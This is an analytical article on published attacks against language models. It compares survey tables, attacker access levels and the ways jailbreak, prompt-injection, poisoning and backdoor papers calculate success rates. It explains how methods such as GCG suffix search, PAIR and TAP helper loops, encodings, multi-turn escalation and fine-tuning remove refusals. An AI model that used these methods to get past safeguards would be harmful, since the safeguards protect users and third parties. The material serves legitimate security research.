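# Comparing published attacks on language models: attacker knowledge, target models and success rates

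## What a summary table of attacks records

A large language model is a machine learning system with a very large number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. It reads some text, predicts what is likely to come next, adds that to the text and predicts again. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly, by its size and its skill at turning context into coherent new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind.

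Developers first pre-train a model to predict text from a huge and uneven collection of web pages, which does not specifically teach it to refuse requests. They then train it on a much smaller set of carefully written sample answers and have people compare its responses with one another. A second model learns from those comparisons how to score a response, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce responses that score well. If the sample answers and comparisons favour declining harmful requests, the model learns to decline them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe these later stages as a way to curb harmful output, and add that attackers can target this layer of protection to recover the harmful capabilities.

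Papers that present an attack on a language model usually report its attack success rate as a percentage. Surveys collect these papers in tables with one row per attack. To understand the tables, readers need some idea of what kinds of attack they list and how the papers calculate the success rate.

### Attacks in training and attacks in use

Vassilev and colleagues make one major distinction, between attacks on a model that developers are still training and attacks on the finished model in use.

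A jailbreak is an attack on a model in use. The attacker is the person typing, who gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse.

Prompt injection also happens while a model is in use, but the attacker need not be the user. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text. If a company sets up an assistant to summarise incoming email, and one email contains an instruction to the assistant, the model may follow it as if the company had written it. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old weakness in database software. They use the term indirect prompt injection when the instructions are hidden in a document, web page or message that the model reads. They also recognise a direct form, in which the user types the overriding instruction, and this form overlaps with jailbreaking.

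Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters part of the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. This is a realistic worry because developers collect pre-training text from all over the public web, and some later stages of training also use contributions from many people.

A backdoor is misbehaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare word. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a good score on ordinary test data gives the user no warning, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning data, but poisoning does not always produce a backdoor, and an attacker who controls the model can instead change its parameters directly.

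Some attacks span both training and use. Vassilev and colleagues mention poisoned training data that teaches a model a phrase that works as a universal jailbreak once the model is in use.

### Three survey tables

Chowdhury, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down the Defenses*, summarise 23 papers: eight on jailbreaks, seven on prompt injection and eight on data poisoning. Their table has ticks for the attacker's access, which runs from white-box (the attacker can use the model's parameters) through grey-box to black-box (the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs). Further columns give a rough attack strategy and the models on which the researchers tried the attack. Three of the rows look like this:

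| Paper | Category | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box | Strategy | Evaluated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues, 2023 (PAIR) | Jailbreak | | | ✓ | Prompt or response | GPT-3.5/4, Vicuna, PaLM-2 |
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 (GCG) | Jailbreak | ✓ | | ✓ | Prompt or response; model-based | Vicuna, ChatGPT, Claude, Llama-2, Pythia, Falcon |
| Shu and colleagues, 2023 (AutoPoison) | Data poisoning | | | ✓ | Prompt or response | OPT (350M, 1.3B, 6.7B) |

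PAIR uses one language model to rewrite a request until another model answers it, GCG searches for text to append to a request, and AutoPoison generates poisoned training examples. The table has no columns for the test data, metric or result, so it shows that PAIR was tried on GPT-4 but not how well it worked.

*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of attacks on deployed models that also lists the dataset, the metric and whether the code is public.

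| Method | Open source | Year | Strategy | Setting | Dataset | Target models | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 2023 | Gradient-based | White-box | AdvBench | Vicuna, LLaMA-2 | ASR, loss |
| PAIR | Yes | 2023 | LLM-based | Black-box | JailbreakBench | Vicuna, Llama-2, GPTs, Claudes, Gemini | ASR, QPS |
| HOUYI (prompt injection) | Yes | 2023 | Assembly of components | Black-box | Five queries | SUPERTOOLS | Manual |

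ASR stands for attack success rate, and QPS for queries per success. AdvBench and JailbreakBench are published collections of harmful requests. In the printed table, the dataset and target models in the GCG row are swapped; the version above corrects this. The error is small, but it shows that a survey table is a second-hand record, typed up from hundreds of papers.

Both surveys list PAIR and GCG, but their entries differ slightly. Chowdhury and colleagues mark GCG as both white-box and black-box, while Wang and colleagues mark it as white-box only. Both choices are defensible, since Zou's team built the attack with access to some models' parameters and then used it on commercial models that they could only query. The surveys also list different target models for PAIR, probably because the two teams worked from different versions of the paper.

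The attack categories are also unreliable. Chowdhury and colleagues classify ProAttack as prompt injection, although the title of the ProAttack paper calls it a backdoor attack. Wang and colleagues list "data poisoning" as the strategy in a well-known paper on indirect prompt injection. Checking when the attacker acted, and on what, is safer than trusting the label.

The review of backdoors by Cheng and colleagues is the only one of the three that includes success rates. For each attack, its summary table lists the attacker's capability, the victim model, the kind of manipulation and trigger ("granularity"), a short description and five performance figures. The rows below include the first two figures and omit the other three, which measure how natural the poisoned text looks.

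| Work | Capability | Victim model | Granularity | Characteristic | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | White-box | Pre-trained language model | Model and data manipulation, word trigger | Task-specific | 100.0 | 91.10 |
| Chen and colleagues | Black-box | Pre-trained language model | Data manipulation, word trigger | Task-agnostic | 51.26 | 92.43 |
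| Xu and colleagues | White-box | Large language model | Data manipulation, sentence trigger | Instruction tuning | 99.31 | 95.57 |

These percentages are easier to compare than most because Cheng and colleagues set up a common benchmark. They tested each attack on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that a model must label positive or negative. They poisoned 10% of the training data each time and measured the results on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. However, they took some figures from the literature instead of measuring them, and they shade those cells purple.

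In this table, the attacker wants the model to label every sentence containing the trigger positive. The success rate is the share of triggered sentences from the other class that the model labels positive. The test involves no harmful requests or refusals. The table also reports clean accuracy, the score on untouched sentences, because a backdoor that ruined the model's ordinary work would soon be noticed. The checklist for *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) likewise pairs the success rate with the share of data poisoned and the model's performance before and after poisoning.

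Other surveys give only the name of the metric or leave it out. Liao and colleagues include an "Evaluation Metric" column, where the entry is "ASR" for most of the jailbreak rows, "Jailbreak success rate" for one of them, and "Human evaluation" for one of the prompt injection rows. Readers can't tell from the table whether the first two are the same quantity. In *Safety at Scale* (2025), which reviews 574 papers, the table on vision models lists method, year, category, target models and datasets, but no metric.

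A reader who wants to rank attacks by success will mostly have to find the percentages in the original papers or in a survey's text. Chowdhury and colleagues leave rates out of their table but quote several in the prose, including 86.1% for HOUYI and 99% for two jailbreak prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Omitting them from the table was arguably sounder, given what goes into such a rate.

### The attack success rate

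The attack success rate is the fraction of test cases in which a judge decides that the attack worked. Calculating it for jailbreaks requires three things.

The researchers need test requests, a fixed set of harmful requests before the attack alters them. They need a target model, meaning the model under attack together with its version, system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), sampling settings and any filters around it. They also need a judge to decide whether each response counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a list of telltale words, a classifier or another language model.

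Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the judge as a function that takes a response and the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. An attack may disguise that request as one for a scene from a novel. If the model replies with a harmless scene, it has complied with the disguised request but given the attacker nothing, so a judge that compares the reply with the original request should return 0.

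With *n* test requests and one judged response to each, the formula is

attack success rate = (*J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *J*ₙ) / *n*

where *J*₁ is the judge's verdict on the first request, *J*₂ on the second, and so on. Say a team has 50 test requests. The attack rewrites each one, the target model responds, and the judge returns 1 for 30 of the responses and 0 for the other 20. The rate is 30/50, or 60%. Now let a stricter judge read the same 50 responses and reject six of the 30 as too vague to help anyone. The rate falls to 24/50, or 48%, and neither the attack nor the model has changed.

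The denominator of an "attack success rate" matters as much as the numerator, because papers report percentages under that name while counting different things as a case. In jailbreak papers a case is usually one request, however many times the attack tried it. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks on models that take images as well as text, instead divides the successful attempts by the total number of attacks. Its evaluation uses a fixed subset of 1,100 attacks per strategy and runs the same subset against every model, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The 86.1% for HOUYI comes from tests on 36 real applications built on language models. A case there is apparently a whole application, since 31 out of 36 gives that figure. For Cheng and colleagues a case is a film-review sentence containing a trigger.

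If a table gives one jailbreak a success rate of 90% and another 60%, it takes more evidence to conclude that the first is the better attack. Chowdhury and colleagues list the general problem of reliably determining whether one attack is more effective than another among their open challenges, and call for a standard benchmark. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a team's new jailbreak scores 0.65 on some system and an existing one scores 0.40. The new jailbreak scored higher in those tests, but calling it superior is a claim about attacks nobody has run yet, and the two numbers aren't enough to support it.

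Their example at least holds the target system fixed, which rows in a survey often do not. The target alone can change the success rate. *SoK* (2025) ran many attacks under one set-up, and with no added defence, the same 16 black-box attacks succeeded on average 26.5% of the time against its black-box models and 36.8% of the time against its white-box models. The 90% row and the 60% row may also differ in the test requests, the judge and the number of tries, and a reader can't tell whether they do from a table that gives only each attack's name, access level and percentage.

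## Attacker knowledge: white-box, grey-box and black-box access

The access columns in a survey table record what an attacker can see and what they can change in a model. Most surveys use three levels of access.

| Level | What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's replies | The text sent to the model |
| Grey-box | Replies, sometimes with token probabilities | The text, sometimes with decoding settings |
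| White-box | Parameters, gradients and every intermediate value | Everything about how the model runs |

To write each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token it knows and then picks one. Chatbot users see only the chosen tokens. Some developers also sell access through a programming interface that returns the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. The interface may also let customers change decoding settings such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token. Extras like these make the access grey-box and can be enough for an attack. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a test of 600 harmful prompts on 11 models, in which varying the decoding settings alone could overcome the models' refusals.

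White-box access usually means having the model's parameters. Anyone who has them can run the model and compute gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to each number in the model's input would change the output. An attacker who wants a particular output can use the gradient to decide which changes to the input to try. The developers of Llama, Qwen and other open-weight models publish their parameters, so anyone can get white-box access to these models.

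### Where the three levels come from

The scheme is older than chatbots. Researchers developed it while studying how to fool classifiers, such as spam filters and programs that label images. In 2013 two teams, one led by Christian Szegedy and the other by Battista Biggio, independently found that gradients make this easy. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, set out a basic version of the procedure. The attacker computes the gradient *g* of the model's error with respect to the input *x*, then takes a small step in the direction that increases the error:

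new *x* = *x* + *ε* · *g* / ‖*g*‖

Here *ε* is the size of the step. The attacker repeats the step until the label changes, often before a person could see any difference in the picture. Computing *g* exactly requires knowing the model's parameters, so this is a white-box attack.

An attacker without the parameters can still estimate the gradient. If an online service returns a confidence score with each label, the attacker can change one number in the picture by a small amount *h*, send the picture again and divide the change in score by *h*. Estimating the full gradient this way takes one query for every number in the picture. Later methods need far fewer queries, typically under 1,000. Some services return only the label, which gives the attacker even less information.

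NIST's current taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) keeps the three levels. White-box attacks assume "full knowledge about the ML system", including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). Black-box attacks assume "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all". Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

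Taken literally, that last example would make most white-box attacks on language models grey-box, because companies that publish a model's parameters rarely publish all its training data. The chapter on generative AI mentions "full knowledge of the ML system including model weights" and refers back to the same definitions. In practice, papers on language models call an attack white-box if it uses the parameters.

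Sources disagree most about grey-box access. *SoK* gives token probabilities as an example of it, while NIST classes attacks that use a classifier's confidence scores as black-box. Shayegani and colleagues instead give as examples of partial access an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who knows the parameters a model had before fine-tuning. The second situation is realistic, since a company can take a published model, train it further and sell access to the result. If a survey marks an attack as grey-box, it could mean any of these kinds of access.

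### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack on one model and then uses it on another. Transfer is a common approach for attackers with only black-box access, but they can also query the target directly, as PAIR does. Shayegani and colleagues therefore overstate it when they write that such an attacker has to build a proxy for the target from its answers and hope that the attack carries over. Attackers of language models often don't need to build a proxy, because they can download an open-weight model. NIST warns that attackers can use open-weight models in this way to attack closed ones.

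The standard example is GCG, which Zou's team built on open models and then used on commercial ones. A single label fits it badly, and Chowdhury and colleagues give it two. *SoK* cites the GCG paper in both branches of its taxonomy but runs the attack only as a white-box one. *Safety at Scale* calls GCG white-box, but its table on vision models lists all the transfer-based attacks as black-box, although they are also developed with full access to some model. Its table on prompt injection also lists JudgeDeceiver as black-box, even though it uses gradients and its listed targets are open-weight models such as Mistral-7B.

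A transfer attack would be clearer as two entries, white-box access to the source model and black-box access to the final target. Each entry also needs its own success rate, because a search can work well on the source model without its result transferring to the target. Research on earlier kinds of model, cited by NIST, found that transfer depends on how vulnerable the target already is and how complex the source model is, so a row that names only the target omits one of these factors.

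### Fine-tuning through a public interface

Some companies let customers upload training examples to fine-tune a private version of a commercial model. Customers never see the model's parameters, but an attacker can still use the service to train away refusals. *Safety at Scale* reports that Qi and colleagues undermined a model's safety training with as few as ten adversarial examples.

Chowdhury and colleagues list three papers on fine-tuning OpenAI's models and give them three different sets of ticks:

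- Chen and colleagues get black-box only.
- Zhan and colleagues get grey-box and black-box.
- Qi and colleagues get white-box and black-box.

Qi's team also fine-tuned Llama-2, whose parameters are public, so the white-box tick makes sense. It is harder to see why the other two papers differ. *SoK* classifies malicious fine-tuning as a white-box attack, which fits someone who has downloaded the model but not a customer of a fine-tuning service.

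A customer who fine-tunes a model through a public interface knows almost nothing about it but can change it a great deal. Grey-box is the closest fit on the three-level scale, because the attacker can fine-tune the model but has no access to its parameters. NIST classifies knowledge and capability separately. The capabilities it lists include query access, control of training data, control of documents that the model will read, and "model control", which covers public fine-tuning interfaces as well as open parameters.

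A black-box label can badly understate an attacker's control over the model, because readers who see only the label will probably assume that the attacker just typed questions into a chat window. Chen's team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ten pieces of personal information. The model then correctly disclosed 650 of 1,000 other pieces the team sought, compared with none before fine-tuning.

### Attacks that need a helper model

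Many attacks, like PAIR, use a second language model to write or revise the prompts. They need only text access to the target, so surveys label them black-box. The attacker still needs a suitable second model, though, and the choice of model can change the result considerably.

*SoK* tests this directly with ABJ, an attack that recasts a harmful request as an analysis task. The researchers ran it against Qwen3-8B with four different helper models and the same judge. The success rate was 61% with Vicuna-13B, 44% with GPT-4o mini, 42% with GPT-5.2 and 27% when Qwen3-8B helped to attack itself. Refusals explain part of the gap. GPT-4o mini refused to help with 12% of the requests and GPT-5.2 with 14%, while Vicuna-13B, an older model without strong refusal training, never refused. But Qwen3-8B never refused either, and it was the worst helper. Picking the best helper for each request would have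 raised the success rate to 88%.

The attacker had the same access to the target in all these runs. Hong's team left out attacks that train their own helper, because their results are hard to reproduce without repeating the training. The study's black-box figures therefore cover only attacks that use a ready-made helper or none.

### Two attacks called AutoDAN

*Safety at Scale* lists AutoDAN as a black-box attack, while *SoK* lists it as one that works only with white-box access. The entries may refer to different attacks, because two papers use the name. Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters prompts and keeps the best ones, while Zhu and colleagues' version uses gradients.

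But both surveys refer to Liu's method. *Safety at Scale* describes a genetic algorithm, and *SoK* cites Liu's paper and runs the genetic version. Chowdhury and colleagues do seem to have confused Liu's paper with Zhu's. They cite Liu's paper and describe its genetic search, but they also call the method "interpretable" and "gradient-based", terms from Zhu's title.

The surveys disagree about Liu's version because its genetic algorithm doesn't use gradients, as in a black-box method, but does need token probabilities from the target. To decide which prompts to keep, it computes how likely the target is to begin its reply with a particular compliant phrase chosen by the attacker. Ordinary chat services don't provide token probabilities for a phrase the model didn't write. Grey-box would be a better label than either of the two the surveys use.

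The same thing seems to have happened with I-FSJ, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. *Safety at Scale* mentions it among black-box methods. *SoK* treats it as white-box-only, and its settings indicate that the attack needs logits, the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities. Although *SoK* defines grey-box access, its taxonomy has only black-box and white-box branches, so grey-box attacks have to go into one of them.

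### Access, budget and what the target offers

Attacks with the same access label can take very different amounts of work. In *SoK*, AutoDAN averaged 166 queries per request against the open models and I-FSJ fewer than three, though both count as white-box. Among the black-box attacks, one sends a single fixed prompt, while GPTFUZZER, which uses a helper model to rewrite prompts, can make up to ten queries and stops at its first success. These counts are rough because for some attacks they include calls to helpers or judges.

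These labels mean different things for attacks and targets. An attack's label gives the least access the attacker needs, while a target's label gives the most access available. An attacker can therefore use a black-box attack on either an open-weight or a closed model, but can use a white-box attack on a closed model only by transfer.

Whether a target counts as white-box or black-box can depend on who hosts it. *SoK* classes DeepSeek-V3 as black-box because the researchers reached it through an online service, although its developer has published the parameters.

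*SoK* found that the same 16 attacks succeeded more often against its white-box models than against its black-box ones. The attackers sent text and read replies in both cases and didn't use the open models' parameters, so the gap can't measure how much access to parameters helps an attacker. The closed models also differ from the open ones in size, safety training and the way their hosts run them.

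### Does more access bring more success?

A better comparison would keep the target the same and vary the attacker's access. *SoK* has figures that come close. Hanbin Hong's team first posted the study in 2025 and revised it in 2026. For it they built a platform called PromptSecurity, which attaches every result to a combination of five things:

⟨*M*, *A*, *D*, *S*, *J*⟩

The team treats two results as directly comparable only if they come from the same target model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge, all with the same settings.

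The study covers 11 target models, 20 attacks and nine defences. Six of the models were available only through online services. The other five are small open-weight models that the researchers could examine from the inside. All 11 faced 16 black-box attacks, and the open ones also faced four white-box-only attacks: I-FSJ, AutoDAN, COLD and GCG. Five of the defences work without access to the model's internals, so the team tested those on every model and the remaining four only on the open ones. Counting runs with no attack or no defence, that makes

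6 × 17 × 6 + 5 × 21 × 10 = 1,662 combinations

and each went through the same 100 harmful requests.

To choose the requests, the team sent 300 from three published collections to 29 models with no attack, then kept the 50 that most often got a harmful answer and the 50 that least often did. The main tests used a temperature of zero, which means that a model always picks its most likely token. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, was given each response but not the request.

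The table shows the results for the five open models with no defence in place.

| Target model | Mean of 16 black-box attacks (%) | Mean of 4 white-box-only attacks (%) | Best black-box attack (%) | Best white-box-only attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 24.8 | 48.3 | 71.0 | 81.1 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 46.4 | 47.0 | 85.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4 | 55.0 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Phi-4 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
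| Qwen3-8B | 44.0 | 30.7 | 97.0 | 78.0 |

White-box-only attacks have a higher mean success rate than black-box attacks on four of the five models, although the difference on Yi and Phi-4 is less than one percentage point. On Qwen3-8B, white-box-only attacks do clearly worse. Across all five models, the mean is 42.3% for white-box-only attacks and 36.8% for black-box attacks. When the models run with defences, the means are almost identical, at 20.9% and 20.8%.

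The two columns average different attacks, with different search methods, budgets and helpers, so the 5.5-point gap between them does not measure the benefit of having the parameters. The white-box-only mean also covers only four attacks, whose success rates over the five models were 72.2% for I-FSJ, 60.9% for AutoDAN, 27.8% for COLD and 8.2% for GCG. Without I-FSJ, that mean drops to 32.3%, below the black-box mean.

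I-FSJ also explains why Qwen3-8B was the one model on which the white-box-only attacks did not lead. The published averages imply that I-FSJ succeeded about 5% of the time on Qwen3-8B and at least 81% of the time on each of the other models. If it had also reached 81% on Qwen3-8B, the white-box-only mean there would have been about 50% instead of 30.7%, and the white-box-only attacks would have led on all five models.

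*SoK* labels only COLD and GCG as "gradient-based" in its taxonomy, and they have the two lowest success rates of the four attacks. So the attacks that made the fullest use of white-box access did worst. GCG's 8.2% is well below the 36.0% of requests that these models answered harmfully with no attack.

GCG's poor result probably reflects how the team ran it more than any weakness of gradient-based search. The team ran it for 500 steps with a batch size of 1, which is a very small search if the batch size is the number of candidates tried at each step. The team also used a fixed Llama-2 template for I-FSJ and AutoDAN on every target, though none of the five targets is a Llama-2 model. Other settings might have produced a different ranking.

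To isolate the effect of access, researchers would need to run the same attack twice against the same model, with the same requests, number of queries and judge, but give the attack less information the second time. For example, they could let AutoDAN choose its prompts using the target's token probabilities, then repeat the search using only the target's written replies. *SoK* contains no pair of runs like this.

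The study's figures can answer a narrower question, about an attacker who is free to choose. Someone with the parameters can still use every black-box attack, so extra access can't lower the best rate available to them:

best of all 20 attacks ≥ best of the 16 black-box attacks

By this measure, the four white-box-only attacks add about 10 percentage points on Ministral-8B, 11 on Yi, 8 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1 on Phi-4. They add nothing on Qwen3-8B, where even an attacker with full access would use GPTFUZZER, which succeeds 97% of the time.

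Even these gains are uncertain, because most of them come from a single run. GPTFUZZER was the best black-box attack on all five models. When the team later ran it three more times on Llama-3.1-8B with the same 100 requests, it scored 100% each time, compared with 90% in the main run and 98% for the best white-box-only attack.

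## Types of jailbreak attack and the success rates they reported

GPTFUZZER and GCG, which had very different success rates in *SoK*, belong to different families of jailbreak. Most published jailbreaks fit into one of about six families, which differ mainly in what the attacker changes and how the attacker learns whether a change helped. How the attacker learns this largely determines how many queries an attack needs.

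### Fixed rewordings and encodings

The simplest attacks apply the same transformation to every request. The attacker might set the request in a fictional scene, translate it into a language that safety training rarely covers, encode it, or present it as a programming task. These attacks involve no search or feedback, need only black-box access, and usually take one query per request.

An encoding works only if the target can decode it, and weaker models often can't. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions. Writing the questions in Base64, a standard way to represent data as plain characters, succeeded 49% of the time on GPT-4 but 14% on GPT-3.5. It never succeeded on Llama 3, although the model gave a harmful answer to 39% of the questions when asked directly. *SoK* found the same pattern with attacks that transform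 the prompt. On the small open models it tested, 24.1% of requests got a harmful answer when asked plainly but not after the transformation, compared with 4.7% on the closed models.

Role-play templates that people share online don't need decoding, but developers can easily learn to recognise them. In tests by Chu and colleagues, one template, AIM, succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 100% on DeepSeek-V3. It never succeeded on Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, probably because those models have learned to reject such prompts.

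A small change to an attack can greatly affect its success rate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites results for CodeAttack, which disguises requests as code and succeeded against Claude 2 24% of the time with Python and 74% with Go.

### Search by a helper model

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, the standard example of an attack that uses a helper model. The helper writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. After each failed attempt, the helper receives the prompt, answer and score, and writes a new prompt.

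PAIR runs 30 of these loops for each request, with up to three attempts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries. The team chose many short loops because most successes came on the first or second attempt. PAIR's success therefore comes more from starting over many times than from refining a single prompt at length.

TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, extends PAIR. In each round the helper writes four new versions of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards the versions that have drifted from the original request, the target answers the others, and the ten best-scoring prompts go on to the next round. With ten rounds, the limit is

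4 + 16 + (8 × 40) = 340 queries per request

but the attack stops at its first success and usually needs far fewer. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, report an average of 28.8 queries on GPT-4.

"Tree of Attacks" also tests how much branching and the off-topic check each contribute. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even with up to 40 repeated runs per request and more queries in total. Without the off-topic check, it succeeded on 72% and needed an average of 55.4 queries. Branching thus accounts for most of the gain in success, and the off-topic check mainly reduces the number of queries.

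In both attacks, the same model scores the attempts during the search and classifies the final result as a success or failure. The search can therefore find prompts that this model wrongly scores as successes, as well as prompts that jailbreak the target. To check for this, Mehrotra and colleagues also labelled responses by hand, and got similar results.

### Genetic and random search

*AutoDAN* (2023), a genetic search by Liu and colleagues, starts with a pool of variations on a handwritten jailbreak. It swaps sentences between prompts, has a language model reword some of the prompts, and replaces individual words, using the target model's token probabilities as feedback.

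The paper adds these ingredients one at a time and measures the success rate on Llama 2:

| Version of the attack | Success rate on Llama 2 (%) |
|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreak, no search | 2.3 |
| Basic genetic search from a plain starting prompt | 27.3 |
| Same search, starting from the handwritten jailbreak | 41.5 |
| With rewording by a language model | 56.2 |
| With a separate search over individual words | 60.8 |

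The handwritten starting prompt and the rewording model together add about 29 points to AutoDAN's success rate. Both are typical of other families of attack, so genetic search accounts for only part of that rate.

GPTFUZZER needs only text access. It starts from jailbreaks that already work, has a helper model alter them, and uses a judge's verdicts as feedback. Random search is a simpler method that makes a random change and keeps it if the score improves. Chu's team tested one random search method, LAA, which had an average success rate of 87% across the nine models.

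### Gradient search for a suffix

GCG leaves the request as it is and adds a string of tokens after it. In Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the string is 20 tokens long and often looks like nonsense. The search tries to make a compliant opening as likely as possible by minimising

loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

where *x* is the request, *s* is the suffix and *y* is the compliant opening. AutoDAN uses the same loss to score its prompts.

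Tokens can't change by tiny amounts the way pixel values can, so GCG uses the gradient only to find promising replacements. It then runs the model on a batch of these candidates and keeps the best one. With 500 steps and 512 candidates per step, a full search takes 256,000 runs of the model, which is practical only for someone who has a copy of it.

GCG can also search for a single suffix that works on many requests. On Llama 2, a suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones, while separate searches for each request succeeded 56% of the time. Once an attacker has such a suffix, each new request takes one query, so GCG's query count can be very high or very low depending on whether a paper includes the search.

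### Escalating conversations and repeated sampling

Crescendo, by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, spreads an attack over several messages. The conversation starts harmlessly and gradually moves towards the forbidden subject, with each message building on the target's earlier replies. The attacker needs only text access, but the service has to keep the conversation history. A filter that checks messages one at a time may not flag any of them.

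PAIR and TAP also run over several rounds, but only the helper model keeps the history. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation. *SoK* describes Crescendo but doesn't test it, because its platform supports only attacks that send the target one message per conversation. Its results therefore can't show how multi-turn attacks compare with other types.

Best-of-N repeatedly sends a request with small random changes until one response counts as a success. It has no helper model and doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones. It needs only black-box access but may need thousands of queries.

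Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test without changing the requests. They sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests a hundred times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. In their main tests, Llama 2 had given no harmful answers to these requests without an attack, but after a hundred tries, a language-model judge counted half of the requests as successes. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, but the result suggests that a model that refuses a request at first may still answer it harmfully on a later try.

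### The original headline rates

The table shows what the GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and TAP papers reported. All four appeared in 2023, but the PAIR and TAP figures come from 2024 revisions. GCG has two rows because its direct and transfer attacks differ in the attacker's access and the number of suffixes.

| Method | Year | Access | Targets | Test set | Judge | Attempts allowed | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
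| GCG, direct | 2023 | White-box | Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B | 100 AdvBench requests | "Reasonable attempt" to comply, with human judgement in some cases | One suffix per request, after 500 search steps | Vicuna 99%, Llama 2 56% |
| GCG, transfer | 2023 | White-box to source models, black-box to targets | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2, PaLM-2 | 388 AdvBench requests | Same as for direct attacks | Up to four suffixes; eight responses at a time from PaLM-2 | GPT-3.5 86.6%, GPT-4 46.9%, Claude 1 47.9%, Claude 2 2.1%, PaLM-2 66.0% |
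| PAIR | 2023 | Black-box | Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2, Gemini Pro | 100 JailbreakBench requests | Llama Guard, a safety classifier | Up to 90 queries | Vicuna 88%, Gemini Pro 73%, GPT-3.5 51%, GPT-4 48%, Llama 2 4%, Claude 1 3%, Claude 2 0% |
| AutoDAN | 2023 | Token probabilities; the paper calls it white-box | Vicuna-7B, Guanaco-7B, Llama-2-7B | 520 AdvBench requests | List of refusal phrases, plus a second check by a GPT model | One final prompt per request, after a search with an iteration limit | By refusal phrases: Vicuna 97.7%, Guanaco 98.5%, Llama 2 60.8% |
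| TAP | 2023 | Black-box | Nine, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-2-7B | 50 AdvBench requests | GPT-4, counting only scores of 10 out of 10 | Up to ten rounds | GPT-4o 94%, GPT-4 90%, Claude 3 Opus 60%, Llama 2 4% |

The GCG paper reports several different success rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two models. Later the text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and the results table gives 86.6% and 46.9%. These table figures count a request as a success if any of four suffixes works. A single suffix optimised only on Vicuna models reached 34.3% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4.

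Reported success rates for the same attack can also differ between papers. When Mehrotra and colleagues re-ran PAIR to compare it with TAP, they got 0% on Llama 2 and 81% on Gemini Pro. Chao and colleagues had reported 10% and 72% on AdvBench requests. On GPT-4, Mehrotra and colleagues got 90% with TAP and 60% with PAIR. This comparison is more informative than comparing the two rows in the table, because the same team ran both attacks on the same requests with the same judge.

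### What later tests found

The models in that table are now several generations old. *SoK* tested some of the same attacks on six newer closed models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and on its five small open models.

| Attack | Mean success on closed models (%) | Mean success on open models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.3 | 36.0 |
| CodeChameleon (encoding) | 56.3 | 46.2 |
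| GPTFUZZER | 43.0 | 84.6 |
| TAP | 20.5 | 32.2 |
| PAIR | 10.0 | 27.4 |
| AutoDAN | Not applicable | 60.9 |
| GCG | Not applicable | 8.2 |

PAIR did no better on the closed models than asking directly, and TAP's success rates on GPT-4 and GPT-4o were far below those originally reported. Better safety training may explain part of the drop, but the attacks had also changed. PAIR averaged one query per request in the study's logs, while the original allowed up to 90. The helper model was GPT-4o mini, whereas Chao's team mostly used Mixtral, an open model with weaker safety training. In that team's tests, replacing Mixtral with GPT-3.5 cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 88% to 69%.

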